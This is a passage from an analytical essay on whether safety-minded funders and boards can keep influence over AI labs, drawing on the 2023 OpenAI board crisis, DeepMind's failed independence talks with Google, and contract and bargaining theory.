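
According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board. It found that the directors had not acted because they thought OpenAI's products were unsafe or insecure, because the company was moving too fast, or because of its finances or anything it had told investors, customers or partners. The review therefore did not support the assumption, common when Altman returned, that the directors had tried to stop something dangerous. Taylor and Summers, who had both joined the board in the settlement that restored Altman, hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct the review, and its lawyers held dozens of interviews and went through more than 30,000 documents.

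WilmerHale accepted that the directors' first public statement gave their reasons accurately, and Taylor told reporters that they had acted in good faith, according to the Daily Journal. But the lawyers found that the directors had rushed, without notifying important partners in advance, investigating fully, or letting Altman answer their concerns. They concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". That is a weaker criticism of the board than it may appear, since a board may dismiss a chief executive simply because it no longer trusts them.

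OpenAI has never published the full review, and the directors who commissioned it got their seats through the settlement. Zilis complained at the trial that the public had not learned what happened. She is not neutral, since she has children with Musk, but outsiders have reason to trust a summary less when they cannot compare it with the report.

Testimony has since filled some of the gaps. Toner said that there was no single cause, and described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty, his candour and his resistance to the board's oversight. McCauley spoke of repeated crises and said "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". The directors also thought Altman had not been open with them about his interest in an OpenAI investment fund. Another grievance was a dispute about Toner. After she published a paper in October 2023 that criticised OpenAI and praised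 Anthropic, Altman told Sutskever that another director thought Toner should leave the board. That director denied having said so.

All this fits WilmerHale's account, but trust and safety are harder to separate than the firm's summary suggests. A board that meets a few times a year learns about the safety of a new model mostly from the chief executive. If it can't rely on what he reports, it can't supervise safety, even when it has no particular danger in mind. Sutskever's memo included an accusation that Altman had misled Murati about whether the company's lawyer thought the GPT-4 Turbo model needed a safety review.

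Under questioning, however, Sutskever proved to have little evidence for this accusation. He had heard it from Murati, had never asked the lawyer about it, and did not know whether the review had taken place. His memo suggested that the directors speak to several other people, but to his knowledge no director did. He said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

Murati supplied much of the evidence against Altman and then did more than almost anyone to bring him back. She testified, according to the Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), that he would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, and that the problems continued after his return. She also said that her concerns were entirely about management, that the board's process was neither trustworthy nor transparent, and that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic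 risk of falling apart". These positions are consistent if she wanted Altman to manage better and never wanted him dismissed. Toner instead thought Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and did not realize that she could decide the outcome herself.

According to Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims. The jurors therefore did not have to decide whether Altman had misled his board. Altman denied under oath that he is dishonest. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jurors took less than two hours and that Musk said he would appeal.

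### A weak position or a badly used one?

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued on the Effective Altruism Forum soon after the crisis that the directors never had much chance of making the dismissal last, because they "only ever had the power that Altman gave them in the first place". Altman had co-founded OpenAI, recruited its staff, interviewed everyone it hired, overseen its contracts with Microsoft, and voted for every member of the board. He had also designed the structure that allowed the board to dismiss him, in 2018 and 2019, when hardly anyone expected the company to be worth tens of billions of dollars. Gwern thought Altman was sincere at the time and regretted the structure once OpenAI succeeded.

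This also explains why they were slow to suspect him. He had refused shares in his own company and arranged for others to be able to fire him, so he did not look like someone who would try to take that power back.

Gwern's claim needs one correction, because Altman had given away only his formal authority. He could not legally undo the dismissal, and the directors could have kept him out for as long as they were willing to accept the consequences. But he still had the confidence of the people whose cooperation a new chief executive would need. The nonprofit's bylaws could not transfer that confidence to Toner or McCauley, who had done little to earn it from the staff themselves. Even Sutskever, who had worked with those employees for years, did not expect them to feel strongly about the dismissal either way.

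Others think the directors had real power and wasted it. MacLellan (2023) wrote during the crisis that they were "massively bungling" the dismissal. Nadella told the court that it had looked like "amateur city" and that he could not get clear answers from the board. The directors' worst mistake was probably staying silent once the dismissal was public. Murati and Sutskever, the two most senior technical people in the company after the founders' departure, both believed that Altman had misled his colleagues. If they had told the staff on Friday evening what they had seen, many employees might have hesitated to sign a letter on Monday. The directors did not secure the support of either before they acted.

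The directors kept their plans secret because they believed Altman would defeat them if he found out, and anyone they consulted at Microsoft or among the executives might have told him. Giving examples afterwards would have exposed Murati, who according to Toner seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much she had contributed to the decision. So some of the board's apparent incompetence came from the weakness Gwern describes. A board sure of its position could have investigated for a month, heard Altman's answers and then dismissed him.

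Fear of a leak explains why the board acted hastily before Friday much better than it explains why the board stayed silent on Saturday and Sunday, when Altman already knew everything and the staff were asking for reasons. By then, silence protected little except the directors' source and perhaps their legal position.

Better preparation would have improved the directors' chances, but probably would not have made them good. The share sale and Microsoft's interest in keeping Altman would have remained however well the directors explained themselves. Another participant in the discussion with Gwern thought they should have acted years earlier, by asking Altman for stronger safeguards while he was still willing to give them, taking advice on corporate politics, and insisting that employees be free to criticise OpenAI in public. This seems right, and it would have been much less damaging to the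 directors than a confrontation in 2023.

The two explanations lead a safety funder to much the same discount, because expected influence is reduced both by the chance that the power is weak and by the chance that the people holding it will mishandle it. The funder pays in advance for influence that other people will exercise in a crisis nobody can foresee, and those people may be inexperienced, divided or badly advised.

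### How closely did these directors resemble a safety funder?

No funder appears to have controlled any of the four votes. Gwern says he confirmed with Open Philanthropy that its arrangement had lapsed after the first three years. Toner had once worked there, but no funder could instruct or replace her or the other three.

Many commentators nevertheless described the dismissal as a coup by effective altruists, whose movement is associated with Open Philanthropy. Gwern used the label for the sake of argument but did not think it fitted these directors, and their own accounts do not fit it either. Toner and McCauley say they acted because they could not supervise a chief executive they did not trust. The four directors agreed about Altman but disagreed sharply on other matters. Sutskever, for example, had at one point supported removing Toner from the board, thought her paper close to obviously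 inappropriate, and strongly opposed a merger with Anthropic.

The comparison between these directors and a funder is loose. A funder with a single board seat might expect to do worse, because the directors had far more formal authority. But it might also do better, because it will rarely want anything as drastic as dismissing a popular founder. It might ask for another month of safety testing, which would affect the staff very little and give Microsoft no reason to offer them jobs.

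Before 17 November, Toner and McCauley could question management, see board papers and vote on OpenAI's plans. Five days later they had lost these powers as well as the argument about Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked the same kind of safety experience. A funder whose nominee joins such a dispute should allow for the influence it will lose if the nominee's side loses, including influence over smaller decisions.

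## Why did DeepMind fail to win independence from Google?

DeepMind's founders never had rights over Google comparable to those of OpenAI's directors, who had the legal right to dismiss their chief executive but could not make the dismissal last. The founders sold their London laboratory to Google in January 2014 for money, computing power and a promise that an ethics board would oversee their most powerful technology. They spent years trying to turn that promise into a structure Google could not undo, until Google ended the talks in 2021.

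The fullest account of those talks is *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. According to its publisher, Penguin Random House, Hassabis gave Mallaby more than thirty hours of conversation, and Mallaby also drew on rivals and on Suleyman, who has since fallen out with Hassabis. The drafts are not public, so outsiders cannot check the terms, and everyone involved has some reason to remember the talks in a way that flatters them.

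### What the early investors kept

Some of DeepMind's first backers were not worried about safety. The billionaire Peter Thiel put in £1.4 million of the first £2 million. Hodson recalls in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for The Economist's magazine 1843, that Thiel said in 2009 his biggest fear was that superhuman AI would take too long to arrive. Jaan Tallinn, the safety funder on DeepMind's board, explained in a comment on the forum post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that his investment fund missed the first round, bought into the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company. Elon Musk, who has often said he fears a big corporation controlling AI, also invested.

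According to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's biography, Facebook offered more money for DeepMind than Google did, and Musk also made a bid, allegedly to safeguard DeepMind for humanity. Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. The reviewer found conflicting evidence on whether Google or Musk had offered more autonomy.

It is also unclear how badly DeepMind needed a buyer. Hodson wrote that the company had plenty of cash and planned to fund its research by designing games, while the review describes tightening finances and a founder who disliked raising money. If Hodson is right, Hassabis could have turned down any offer that lacked firm guarantees, and he was never in as strong a position again.

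Google paid $600 million, which would have made Tallinn's 1% worth about $6 million. It also became the only shareholder, so the early investors lost their votes along with their shares. The notes to *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2020* describe him as a former investor director of DeepMind. Tallinn had invested to displace investors who didn't care about safety, but Google then bought him out, which he could hardly have prevented with 1% of the shares. A safety funder who backs a startup should expect to lose influence in a similar way if the startup does well, because other companies often buy successful startups and seldom want to keep the old investors' directors.

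### The ethics board

Hodson revealed that Google had put its promise of an ethics board into a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which it and DeepMind signed in the year before the sale. Senior barristers in London drafted the agreement, which gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that this gave DeepMind solid legal backing, and another source said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement.

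This agreement was the strongest document DeepMind's founders ever got, since both sides had signed it and it was apparently binding. But it applied only to AGI, and people disagree about what counts as AGI. Until someone established that DeepMind had built it, Google could make all of an owner's ordinary decisions, such as setting budgets, moving staff and choosing products. Hodson does not say who would decide whether DeepMind had built AGI.

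It is also unclear who could have enforced the agreement. After the sale, Google owned DeepMind, the other party to the contract. A sole shareholder can normally replace a company's directors, and the new directors may decline to sue the owner. The agreement may have dealt with this, perhaps by giving Ethics Board members the right to sue, but no such clause is public.

The board appears to have met only once, in August 2015, at the headquarters of Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Musk and Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn attended. Musk, an early investor, thus still had some access to DeepMind after the sale, though by invitation. There is no sign in the published accounts that the board made a decision at the meeting that bound Google.

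By December 2015, Musk and Hoffman were both backing a new competitor, OpenAI. Mallaby writes that they had listened to DeepMind's plans and "then used what they had heard to double-cross" Hassabis. Musk and Hoffman might describe it differently, and Musk had plenty of other reasons to start a rival. But Hassabis would understandably not want to bring in outsiders again. DeepMind needed people who understood advanced AI and did not answer to Google, and in 2015 many such people were rich enough to build advanced AI themselves.

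The board still existed in some form, at least on paper. In October 2017, according to Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups*, Suleyman said that an internal board was considering the ethics of AGI, which he treated as a problem ten to thirty years away. DeepMind still kept the board's membership secret, so outsiders could not tell whether it was doing anything.

### The 2016 term sheet

In the same month as the SpaceX meeting, Google announced that it would reorganise under a new parent company, Alphabet. Google co-founder Larry Page would run Alphabet, and Sundar Pichai would run Google, which remained by far the largest part. Alphabet's smaller businesses would have their own chief executives. This made it easier to imagine DeepMind as a separate company with its own board.

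DeepMind's leaders proposed a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. Five votes would make a majority, so either side could win by persuading two of the independents. The board's independence would have depended largely on who chose the three independents and who could replace them. The proposal was much more ambitious than the Ethics Board because it would have covered the laboratory's ordinary business as well as a technology that did not yet exist.

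In 2016 DeepMind and Google got as far as a term sheet, a document listing the main points of a deal. Term sheets usually don't bind either side until both sign a full contract. Google had much less to lose than DeepMind by refusing to sign, because without a contract it would still own the whole laboratory.

Pichai objected, reasonably, that AI was central to Google. Google had paid for DeepMind and was covering its losses, and no chief executive would happily hand a technology that might transform the company's main products to a board on which Alphabet had only a third of the votes. The founders' case for independent oversight grew stronger the more powerful they expected AI to become, but so did Google's reason to keep control.

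Page was more sympathetic. Hodson called him the closest thing Hassabis had to a boss and noted his lifelong interest in AI. Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin held most of Alphabet's votes, so they could have overruled Pichai. But according to the LessWrong review, they were not active enough in the company to offset Pichai's concern with the nearer term.

### The plan to leave

Hassabis and Suleyman then planned to raise $5 billion and make DeepMind independent again, and Reid Hoffman pledged $1 billion of it. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which draws on Mallaby's research, reports that lawyers and bankers worked for three years to persuade Google to let DeepMind go.

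Hoffman's pledge was generous, but there was no deal for it to fund. There is no public sign that the pledge was binding, and even if it was, DeepMind still had to find the other four-fifths of the $5 billion. DeepMind lost £282 million (roughly $360 million) in 2017, so $5 billion would have covered losses of that size for almost fourteen years.

The main problem was that Google owned DeepMind and did not have to sell it at any price. The founders could resign and start again, but they would have to leave behind the code, patents and computers, and might face lawsuits if they tried to take their colleagues with them. They also had money at stake. Hodson estimated that Hassabis's shares from the sale to Google were worth around £100 million, and a source close to the company told him that Alphabet had delayed by two years the date when the founders could leave with their full payment.

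The founders' best threat was that staff might follow them if they left. Hodson thought this gave Hassabis considerable power, since many employees felt closer to him than to Google, and Google much preferred having them at DeepMind to losing them to Facebook or Apple. OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 how effective such a threat can be, but they had Microsoft's offer to fall back on. DeepMind's researchers had nowhere comparable to go together. Hodson also considered Hassabis unlikely to leave because he cared about building AGI above all else, and Google could probably see that too.

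### From the announcement in 2017 to the end of the talks

In June 2017 DeepMind's leaders told their staff about the plan for independence. This committed Hassabis and Suleyman far more than it committed Google, because they had raised their employees' hopes and would lose face if the plan failed. Google then marked up the proposal with deletions and changes, which it was free to do because it had signed nothing.

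The talks revived, and in 2018 a new term sheet provided for $15 billion over ten years. On paper, this was the closest the founders came to a separate and well-funded DeepMind. The $1.5 billion a year was about four times DeepMind's 2017 loss, and it would have spared the founders from relying on Hoffman and other investors they had not yet found.

The deal collapsed after John Giannandrea, Google's head of search and AI, left for Apple in April 2018. His departure may not have been the only cause, and Pichai's original objection remained. But the episode shows how little protection a term sheet offers. A full, signed contract would have held Google to the same obligations to DeepMind regardless of who ran its AI work.

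That November, Google took over DeepMind Health, the part of DeepMind that Suleyman had set up in 2016 to build an app that would warn hospital doctors when a patient was deteriorating. He had promised that nobody would ever link patient data to Google accounts, products or services, and had appointed an independent panel of prominent people from British health care and technology to review the work. The news that Google would absorb DeepMind Health came five days after Google announced its own health division. Hodson found that DeepMind had given its partner hospitals three days' notice.

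Many people thought Suleyman's promise had been broken. DeepMind denied this, saying that no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent and that everyone had agreed that combining the teams made sense. The hospitals could refuse to transfer their contracts, but the panel had no such power. One member, Mike Bracken, had already quit in December 2017 because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than to real oversight. According to several people familiar with the event, he had asked Suleyman to give members the powers of non-executive directors, and Suleyman scoffed. (DeepMind said it had no recollection of this.) The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, defended it by saying that members could speak freely because they owed no duty of confidentiality. That is an advantage if a company fears embarrassment, but it did not let the panel stop Google from reorganising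 its own subsidiary.

DeepMind's position inside Alphabet weakened further at the end of 2019. Page stepped down, and Pichai became chief executive of Alphabet as well as Google. Any new agreement would now need approval from Pichai, who had objected in 2016. Suleyman, who had pressed hardest for an ethics and safety board, also left DeepMind for a job at Google.

In April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that the talks were over. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the options had included a partial spin-out and a legal structure that nonprofits use. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would still review DeepMind's work. The founders had asked for a board on which Alphabet would hold only three of the nine seats.

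Nobody has said publicly whether the agreement from the 2014 sale is still in force. If so, it may soon matter a lot, because Hassabis told his staff in August 2026 that he felt AGI was "close at hand".

### From subsidiary to division

ChatGPT made DeepMind much less separate from the rest of Google. According to The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, a review of Mallaby's book, Hassabis had free rein in London, but this worked less well under the more commercially minded Pichai. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Pichai demanded that DeepMind turn to building a large language model, which became Gemini. Hassabis accepted, and told Mallaby a few months later that "this is wartime".

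In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. Pichai expected the combined teams to make much faster progress, according to *Google's big AI push will combine Brain and DeepMind into one team*. Hassabis became head of the whole group, which extended his authority to people who had never worked for DeepMind. But he now had to produce the models that Google's products depended on. A lab with that job is much harder to separate from its owner than one that publishes papers about board games and proteins.

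A dispute over military work in 2026 showed how little power staff had to reverse Google's decisions. In February 2025, Google had dropped its published pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In April 2026, it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Some of the London staff began a campaign for a union in May, but Google declined to recognise it voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, the British conciliation service. Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on DeepMind's safety team, resigned in June after months of unsuccessful internal advocacy.

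An independent DeepMind might have refused the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic did, and the Pentagon responded by designating it a supply-chain risk. But OpenAI signed a similar agreement, so independence from a large parent company did not guarantee refusal. It is also unclear whether DeepMind's leadership would have resisted, since Hassabis and one other executive signed the blog post explaining Google's change of principles in 2025.

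On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Google did not appoint another chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Pichai and Hassabis published their messages to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Pichai wrote that Kavukcuoglu would oversee Gemini's development, research on frontier AI, and the Gemini app. Hassabis wrote that he himself had decided it was the right time to hand over, so that he could concentrate on the larger questions around AGI, and that he would continue to advise Pichai and DeepMind's leaders.

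*Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026) reports that three anonymous DeepMind engineers saw the change as a loss of independence. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend", and another said that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Engineers also worried about the firewall that had long separated the laboratory from Google. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that power was not moving to California, that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London, and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu.

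Both descriptions may be accurate. Kavukcuoglu has worked at DeepMind for over 13 years, and he may well protect its researchers' freedom to choose their projects. But a safety funder would care more about the power to withhold a model from a customer or delay a release. DeepMind was months late with an important model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, and had lost several well-known researchers to competitors, so Google had ordinary commercial reasons for a change of management. Still, under the new arrangement Hassabis advises on decisions he used to make. His title is chair, but he does not chair the board of an independent company, because Alphabet still owns all of DeepMind and can change his role again.

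On the same day, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left to co-found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that aims to automate research in science and engineering. Dean explained that outside a public company the team could make choices that were not purely in its financial interest (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). DeepMind's founders had wanted similar freedom. Alphabet helped Dean get it, as a founding investor and supplier of computing power, probably because he was starting something new with a few colleagues, whereas DeepMind's founders had asked Google to give up control of a laboratory it already owned.

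### Can a safety funder learn from DeepMind?

Hassabis and Suleyman were founders bargaining with an owner, so their experience is only a rough guide to what a funder can expect. In some ways they were much better placed than a funder. They ran the laboratory every day, knew more about the technology than almost anyone at Google, and had the loyalty of researchers whom Google badly wanted to keep. A donor with a board seat has none of these advantages. On the other hand, a funder who negotiates before paying can still walk away with its money, whereas DeepMind's founders had already sold. (The next section explains why this weakens a person's position so much.)

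The founders also wanted more than safety. Besides keeping AGI out of a corporation's hands, independence would have let them choose their own research and might have made them more powerful. Mallaby told Axios that the classic criticism of Hassabis is that he is so consumed with winning the race that it distorts DeepMind's mission. If the critics are right, an independent DeepMind might not have been much more cautious than Google. We can therefore learn much more from the failed talks about how hard it was to get a promise of autonomy into a binding contract than about how much safety the world lost.

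Google did not take everything at once, and anyone who assumed in 2014 that DeepMind would lose its freedom within a year or two would have been badly wrong. Five years after the sale, Hodson wrote that Google had not interfered much, apart from the health business. Google also covered large losses while DeepMind's scientists worked on problems with no obvious product. This helped to produce AlphaFold, the program for predicting the shapes of proteins that earned Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize.

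That freedom lasted about nine years without the new legal structure the founders wanted. It seems to have survived because Page liked the work, the publicity was excellent, and Google did not urgently need DeepMind for anything else. A funder might reasonably give such goodwill some value, especially for modest requests in quiet years. But the founders wanted protection for when AI became powerful and valuable, and by then Google had a much stronger reason to take control.

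Leaving Google would have brought different pressures. OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, according to Axios. At that rate, the $5 billion that Hassabis and Suleyman hoped to raise would have lasted a little over four months, and the $15 billion in the 2018 term sheet, meant to last ten years, would have lasted about thirteen months. To stay among the leading laboratories, an independent DeepMind would have had to raise far more from investors, who would have had their own demands.

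## Why does influence shrink after the money is paid?

A safety funder loses bargaining power after its last payment, which is one of several reasons to expect its influence to fall over time. DeepMind's founders were in much the same position when they asked Google for independence after selling it their company, because Google no longer had to offer them anything. Economists and lawyers have studied this loss of bargaining power in mines, factories and startups.

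### Bargaining power goes with the money

In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, the published version of his Nobel lecture, Hart (2017) illustrates the problem with the example of a power plant that opens next to a coal mine. The two sign a long-term contract for coal. The plant needs pure coal, but nobody can list in advance every impurity that might matter. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the one that does. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract may allow the mine to supply it. The mine's owner can then demand a high price for better coal, because the plant would have to pay a great deal to bring in coal from elsewhere. Economists call this hold-up. One side commits resources that are worth much less outside the relationship, and the other side uses that dependence to demand better terms.

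A longer contract would not solve this, because every real contract is incomplete. In the 1980s Sanford Grossman and Hart, and later Hart and John Moore, studied who gets to decide whatever a contract leaves out. They called the power to make those decisions the residual control right, and argued that owning something means holding this right over it. The power plant can therefore protect itself by buying the mine, because it can then order low-ash coal and replace a manager who refuses to supply it.

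A grant agreement has gaps too. In 2017 nobody could have written a clause about when to release ChatGPT. Whoever controls the company decides such matters. A donation gives the funder no control, and a board seat gives it only a small share of the residual control. The funder also has less leverage than the power plant once it has paid in full, because the plant still pays for each delivery and can threaten to stop, while the funder has nothing left to withhold. When its grant to OpenAI began, Open Philanthropy could have threatened to withhold at most $30 million. This fell to $20 million after the first annual payment and to zero after the third.

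In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), Raymond Vernon described a similar decline in the power of multinational companies over the governments of countries where they invest. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains how his "obsolescing bargain" works. Before a mining company invests, it can choose among several countries, so a government has to offer good terms. Once the company has dug the mine, it cannot move it, so the government can raise taxes, impose new conditions or seize the mine. The government is more likely to do so if the mine proves far more profitable than anyone expected, or if local firms learn to run it themselves. If a safety funder is like the mining company and an AI company is like the government, the funder can expect its best terms just before it pays, and is more likely to lose influence if the AI company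 does unexpectedly well.

Vernon's model fits the mines and oil fields seized in the early 1970s better than it fits most other investments. Eden and colleagues, who want to revise the model, admit that most scholars in their field thought it had outlived its usefulness. One study found that foreign manufacturers tended to keep their bargaining power, especially in high technology. In Mexico, foreign carmakers even gained power after they arrived, because they built strong ties with local firms and the government hoped for more of their technology. In 1971, Chile nationalised the copper mines of two American companies, Kennecott and Anaconda. Kennecott, which had built alliances inside and outside the country, got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no allies in Chile, got none.

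The investors who kept their power either had more to offer or had made allies the government did not want to upset. A safety funder could try to do both. Thomas and Worrall, in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, point out that a government may gain in the short term by seizing an investment but has a long-term reason to stay on good terms with investors. An AI company that expects to ask the same funder for more money has a similar reason to keep its word.

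Holding back part of the money also helps a funder keep its influence, but perhaps not for long. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that $35 billion of the $50 billion Amazon agreed to invest depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* cites a Financial Times report of 31 July that Amazon had completed the investment, four months after the deal was announced. A safety funder would want to keep its bargaining power for years, which would require a company that still wanted the next payment.

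The clearest evidence against this explanation would be an AI company giving up something valuable for a funder from whom it expected no more money. OpenAI let Karnofsky stay on its board for more than a year after Open Philanthropy's payments ended, which counts slightly against the explanation, but OpenAI gave up almost nothing by keeping a friendly director.

### Larger backers arrive

Microsoft's $1 billion investment in July 2019 was 100 times the $10 million a year that Open Philanthropy was giving, and it also made Microsoft OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider (OpenAI, 2019). In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft reports having paid $11.9 billion of the money it had promised to invest, about 400 times Open Philanthropy's entire grant. Microsoft also recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in that year alone, about 2,400 times Open Philanthropy's annual giving.

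A company has most reason to listen to the backers it needs most. Open Philanthropy's grant was a substantial part of OpenAI's income as a nonprofit, but it would have been about 0.025% of the $122 billion funding round that OpenAI completed in 2026. New backers also want their own rights. In a typical startup, according to a guide that Fan and Nguyen cite, the lead investor supplies between 30% and 80% of a funding round and sets its financial terms. Each round may therefore give power to investors who made no promises to the early funder.

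An early investor's share of the votes usually falls as well. If a funder owns 10% of a company and buys no more shares, and the company then holds five funding rounds, each selling new shares equal to a fifth of the enlarged company, the funder ends up with 10% × 0.8⁵, or about 3.3%. Even Microsoft's share of OpenAI fell in the year to June 2026, to about 25%, because of OpenAI's restructuring and new investment. Early shares can still be a bargain, as Amazon paid more than four times as much as Microsoft for a stake about a fifth of the size. A donor doesn't get this benefit from giving early.

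Venture capitalists often agree in advance to give up control if a company succeeds. Hart describes a study by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg of contracts between venture capitalists and startups. If the company did badly, the investor often got full control, and if it did very well, the investor gave up most of its control rights. This makes sense for an investor who wants a profit, because the founder of a failing company may want to keep it going even if its assets would be worth more elsewhere, and the investor needs the power to step in. The investor doesn't need that power to make money when the company is thriving.

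A safety funder has little use for influence over a failing AI company, because the company is unlikely to build anything dangerous. The funder most needs influence if the company succeeds, which is also when larger investors arrive and the staff's shares become valuable. If the funder copied a standard venture contract, its rights could lapse at that point.

A funder could slow this loss by securing a right that does not depend on its share of the money. Larry Page and Sergey Brin still held most of Alphabet's votes many years after outsiders had invested in Google, so early control can survive heavy later investment. But they were the founders, and investors were eager to buy on almost any terms. A more encouraging example for safety funders would be a small early backer that kept a veto after others invested billions of dollars, and used it successfully.

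Even large backers do not always get their way. Microsoft would lose an enormous customer if OpenAI collapsed, which limits the threats it can credibly make.

### The people in charge may not know enough to decide

Keeping a legal right is not enough to preserve influence if its holders do not know when to use it. Aghion and Tirole (1997) argue in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* that whether formal authority brings real authority, meaning effective control over decisions, depends mainly on who has information.

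Their model has a superior, such as a board, and a subordinate, such as the management. Several possible projects look alike at first, and some are so bad that nobody would want to pick a project at random. The board learns what each project is worth with probability *E*, and the management with probability *e*. Either can improve its chances by working harder. The board would gain *B* from the project it likes best. If the management's favourite goes ahead instead, the board gains *αB* on average, where *α* is between 0 and 1 and measures how well the management's favourite suits the board.

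A board that is informed picks its own favourite. If only the management is informed, it recommends its own favourite, and the board approves because it expects to gain something and cannot identify anything better. The management then has real authority, even though the board could legally refuse. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Before subtracting the cost of its own effort, the board can therefore expect to gain

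*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

Now suppose that the management has the formal right to decide. It picks its own favourite whenever it is informed, and follows the board's suggestion only when it is not. The board can then expect *eαB* + (1 − *e*)*EB*. If both sides work equally hard in the two arrangements, the difference between these sums is what the formal right is worth to the board:

*Ee*(1 − *α*)*B*.

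The right to decide matters only when both sides are informed and they disagree. Suppose part-time directors understand 20% of the decisions, managers understand 90%, and *α* is 0.5. The right is then worth 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 9% of *B*. If the directors understood every decision, it would be worth 45%. Their ignorance therefore removes four-fifths of the right's value, even though the bylaws haven't changed.

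The formula also shows that a board's right is most valuable when its aims differ sharply from the management's, but this is also when managers have the most reason to withhold information. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a manager only volunteers information that would help the board investigate if they expect to do better from an informed board's choice than from getting their own way. OpenAI's directors may have had this problem when they learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, though busy managers can also forget to inform their board.

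Aghion and Tirole identify other conditions that lead a board to approve whatever it receives. The board may have too much to supervise, or too little time before a decision. If several people share responsibility, each may leave the checking to the others. Aghion and Tirole also observe that directors who get involved only when the documents arrive usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report. An AI company racing its competitors is likely to give its directors many urgent decisions about technology they do not fully understand.

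Directors can increase *E* by spending more time at the company, hiring their own experts and talking to employees without managers present. But managers who expect the board to overrule them have less reason to look for good projects. We would have to doubt that directors' ignorance is a major problem if board minutes showed part-time directors regularly changing managers' proposals, and managers later agreeing that the changes were well informed.

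### Staff and suppliers can refuse to cooperate

OpenAI's directors knew what they wanted in 2023, but they had to take Altman back because hundreds of employees threatened to quit. Aghion and Tirole's basic model leaves out quitting because it assumes that the board's choice never makes subordinates worse off than doing nothing. They note that quitting becomes relevant once the board's favourite project can hurt the subordinate badly. Hart similarly argues that buying the coal mine would not be worth much if its manager were indispensable, because the manager could demand a huge pay rise before agreeing to supply better coal. Together, the OpenAI employees were as indispensable as that manager.

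*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter published by the Harvard Law Review in 2025, explains why such people may push an AI company towards profit. Hart and Luigi Zingales use "amoral drift" to mean the tendency of public companies to abandon their social commitments. They argue that a shareholder with very few votes feels little responsibility for what happens to the company, and so may sell to a bidder who plans to raise profits by behaving worse. They add that directors who fear such a bidder make the company behave worse to keep their jobs.

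OpenAI and Anthropic tried to prevent this by limiting shareholders' power over their boards. The chapter argues that they were guarding against the wrong people. Both companies had also given large stakes in their future profits to "superstakeholders", the chapter's term for employees and technology companies whose work or computers they depended on. An ordinary shareholder who dislikes a decision can complain or sell, but an engineer or a cloud provider can stop the company from working.

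Startups pay employees in shares because they have little cash and banks are reluctant to lend to them. An employee who receives only a salary has reason to prefer a stable company, because they may lose their job if a risky plan fails and gain little if it succeeds. Shares give employees much more to gain from success, and so more reason to accept risk. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year, according to the chapter, so shares worth $1 million would have risen to roughly $2.8 million, ignoring dilution from new shares.

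The argument fits the events of November 2023 well, but the chapter describes its account of what happened inside OpenAI as speculation. The employees had other reasons to be angry, and a threat to leave need not favour profit. For example, researchers who are hard to replace could refuse to work on a model they thought reckless. Google's staff had little success when they objected to its Pentagon agreement in 2026, perhaps because only a small minority signed the letter of objection and nobody had offered to hire them as a group.

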